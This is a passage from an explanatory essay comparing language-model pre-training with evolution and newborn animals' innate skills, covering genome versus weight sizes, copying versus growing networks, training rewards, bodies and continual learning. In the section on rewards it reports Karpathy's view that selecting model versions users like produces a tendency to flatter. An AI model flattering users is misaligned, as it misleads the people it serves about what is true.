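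Zador had reached a similar position in 2019 by considering image classifiers. One system learned from more than ten million labelled examples, and a child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for about four months to collect as many answers. Children do not learn like this, so the training must provide some of what evolution gave the child, which is why Zador used the phrase "supervised evolution". Pre-training on text does not need people to write labels, because the next word in a document serves as the right answer, but Zador's point about replacing evolution still applies.

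In *AGI is still a decade away*, Patel objects that evolution supplies only "the algorithm to find the knowledge", a point he took from an earlier interview with Sutton. On this view, the closest counterpart of the genome would be the network's design and training program, and pre-training would correspond to a lifetime of learning.

Karpathy accepted part of this. He answered that pre-training gives the network knowledge and, separately, develops internal machinery for tasks such as *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a new pattern from examples in the text it is processing. He regards the machinery as the valuable part, suspects that the knowledge sometimes hinders it, and wants to find a way to keep only a "cognitive core". Patel had made a related point, that pre-training may resemble evolution to the extent that it produces something that learns better.

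The animal evidence does not cleanly separate knowledge from algorithm. Chicks that have never seen anything prefer the way animals with backbones move, and chicks reared with teleporting objects still look for a hidden object where it disappeared. Both are closer to knowledge about the world than to a general method of learning. A foal inherits a skill, its stepping rhythm, nearly ready to use. Evolution provides both knowledge and algorithm, though far less knowledge than pre-training does, so Patel's objection is stronger as a claim about proportions than as a strict division.

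#### Animals, ghosts and squirrels

Karpathy calls language models "ghosts" rather than animals, and describes them as imperfect replicas of people, distilled from what people have written. In his analogy, ghosts are to animals as planes are to birds. Ghosts might become more like animals with further training, or they might stay permanently different and still be extremely useful.

Zador compared planes with birds to argue that a machine that does what people do would have to follow the brain's design principles. A plane flies faster and further than a bird but cannot dive into the water to catch a fish. Language models have weakened that conclusion. They write and reason in ways that Zador did not anticipate in 2019, using an architecture that engineers developed for translation rather than from a study of the brain.

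Sutton stresses that people and animals both learn from experience. In Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 conversation with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, he says that "no animal learns by supervised learning", because nobody can give an animal examples of how to twitch its muscles. Even a child who is told that the capital of France is Paris must work out alone how to pronounce the word. Karpathy agrees. An animal may watch another animal do something, he writes, but no one operates its body for it during training, whereas pre-training normally corrects the model's output directly.

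Although he wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton does not reject a built-in start in the 2026 conversation. He says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends" and have become enemies only in practice. Javed says more explicitly that developers can do as much pre-training as they like. They object that the learning then stops. Sutton calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, which he says makes up only a fifth or a quarter of intelligence.

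The four therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. None of them thinks that animals start from nothing or that pre-training copies evolution in detail. Karpathy and Zador compare evolution and pre-training by function, since both provide a starting point that learning alone would take far too long to reach. Patel compares what the learner receives, and Sutton compares what the learner does next.

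### How much information each one hands over

A genome and a file of weights can be compared in bytes. Patel gives Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in 2024, as an example. Its 70-billion-weight version learned from about 15 trillion *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up:

70 × 10⁹ weights × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

That is about 190 times the 0.75 gigabytes that a human genome can hold. Patel's figure of three gigabytes for the genome allows a byte for each base, but two bits are enough. A model with a trillion weights, which Sutton and Javed are aiming for, would be about 2,700 times the size of the genome.

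Information per connection is a more useful comparison than total information, because the human brain has about 1,400 times as many connections as this model has weights.

| What the learner starts with | Size | Connections to specify | Bits available per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm genome | 25 megabytes | about 7,000 | about 29,000 |
| Weights of Llama 3 (70 billion) | 140 gigabytes | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 16 |
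| Compressed genome for the digit network of Shuvaev and colleagues | 8 kilobytes | 636,010 | 0.1 |
| Human genome | 0.75 gigabytes | 10¹⁴ | 0.00006 |

The two animal genomes also have to build a body, so their figures are upper limits. By this measure, a pre-trained language model is much closer to the roundworm than to a person or a zebra. Its inheritance is large enough to specify every connection separately, and the worm's genome could be too.

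Pre-training also compresses information, in this case the training text into the weights. If a token averages about four characters, 15 trillion tokens make up some 60 terabytes of text, over 400 times the size of the weights. Patel calculates that the model stores only about 0.07 bits per training token, and Karpathy calls the result "a hazy recollection" of the documents. The weights are small relative to the training text, while a mammal's genome is also tiny relative to the network it has to produce. Zador thinks that fitting the instructions for a large network into a small genome favours general wiring rules, and cites the similar wiring of the visual and auditory parts of the cortex. Ordinary pre-training doesn't have to encode the network in something much smaller, so it lacks this pressure.

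### Copying a network and growing one

A developer can copy a model's weights exactly, and every copy behaves identically given the same input and the same random choices. According to Patel, a model's weights are in effect the brain itself, but the sperm and egg contain nothing of the kind, so an animal's brain "has to be grown", and even genetically identical animals can differ in their wiring.

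Copying gives machines a Lamarckian form of inheritance, in which they start with what their predecessors learned. This makes the slow route of the Baldwin effect unnecessary. When developers build on a fine-tuned model, the learned weights pass directly to the next version. Sutton expects that instead of retraining each future robot from the internet, people will "just copy the agent and keep learning from there".

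Hinton and Nowlan explained why Lamarckian inheritance would be difficult for animals even if biology permitted it. To write a learned skill into DNA, the body would have to work out which genetic changes would make development produce the same skill in the next generation. It would have to work backwards through a developmental process that is complicated and partly random. Shuvaev and colleagues solve a version of this problem when they train the small network to reproduce the large one's weights. This is feasible because "development" in their experiments is a simple calculation, with no embryo. Copying weights avoids the problem but requires a file that lists every connection.

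### What gets rewarded

During pre-training, a language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the training program adjusts all the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, the same measure of error as for image classifiers. In bits, the error is 2 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of one in four, and 1 if it gave one in two. The program repeats this for trillions of tokens. An animal's evolutionary "score" is the number of its offspring, a single number for a whole life that doesn't show which connection was at fault. The huge number of lives has compensated for this, and Zador puts that number at countless quadrillions over hundreds of millions of years.

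Evolution and language model training differ in their goals as well as in the amount of feedback. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy writes that survival in a dangerous world gave animals drives such as fear, curiosity and the wish for status. Language models first learn to imitate human text. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for completing tasks, and developers select versions that users like, which he thinks produces a tendency to flatter. He describes this as less biological evolution and more "commercial evolution".

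Karpathy also argues that animals face more pressure to be generally competent, since for a language model "failing to do a task does not mean death". This is doubtful as a general rule. Zador holds that selection pushes animals to learn only what they need to survive, and a spider that hunts very well can do little else. Karpathy's claim is more defensible for the skills an animal needs every day, because a serious gap in any of them could kill it, while a model can have very uneven abilities and still be valuable.

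The difference in goals matters for the comparison with newborn animals because text contains very little of what a foal needs. People write about walking, but no one writes down the sequence of muscle commands that the spinal cord supplies. Predicting text is therefore a poor way to acquire the skills precocial animals are born with, though it is a good way to acquire the knowledge people put into words.

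### Whether the learner has a body

Evolution shapes a nervous system together with the body it controls. The foal's spinal rhythm suits the length and springiness of its legs because both come from the same genome and were selected together. Javed gives a human example of how a skill depends on the body. If he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", he would make a different sound. Each speaker therefore has to learn the right movements by experience.

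Language models have no muscles to coordinate and no body to keep alive, but they learn from text produced by people with bodies, which is why Karpathy describes them as still rooted in animal intelligence. Systems with bodies can also be pre-trained, such as robot policies trained on recordings of other robots. But a policy trained on many robots has to fit machines with different legs and motors, while a foal inherits neural circuits from ancestors whose legs were almost the same as its own.

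### Whether learning continues in use

An animal's brain changes throughout its life, while a language model's weights usually stay fixed after release. Sutton's main complaint is that "the weights never change". Karpathy draws the same contrast, describing a model that starts up from fixed weights, processes its tokens "and then dies".

Models adapt within a conversation. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token. Patel estimates that in Llama 3 these take up about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly 35 million times as much as the weights keep from each token of training. Karpathy compares this store to working memory, and the weights to what a person remembers of a book read a year ago. The adaptation ends with the conversation unless a program saves notes for the next one. Sutton replies that this can't replace changing the weights, because the model formed its concepts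 by changing its weights and should be able to keep forming new ones.

Javed mentions one exception, the autocompletion model in the code editor Cursor, which is updated regularly based on how people use it. These updates pool data from many users. Learning from a single stream of experience is harder, because adjusting all the weights to fit one new example damages what they already store, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

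Sutton calls this "totally curable". He proposes giving every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights hardly change. He would also regularly add new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up a network's initial variety. He and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems on these principles. Javed doubts that the methods would work on an existing language model, since a network would have to learn its learning speeds from the beginning of training. If he is right, current pre-training would be a poor starting point for the kind of learning that animals do during their lives.

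The comparison with newborn animals focuses on the moment when fixed weights matter least. A calf's first steps depend on abilities it already has, and an observer could not tell from those steps alone whether its nervous system would ever change again. Whether it can change becomes visible later, when the calf grows heavier, injures a leg or moves to new ground. Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk, but who learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet.
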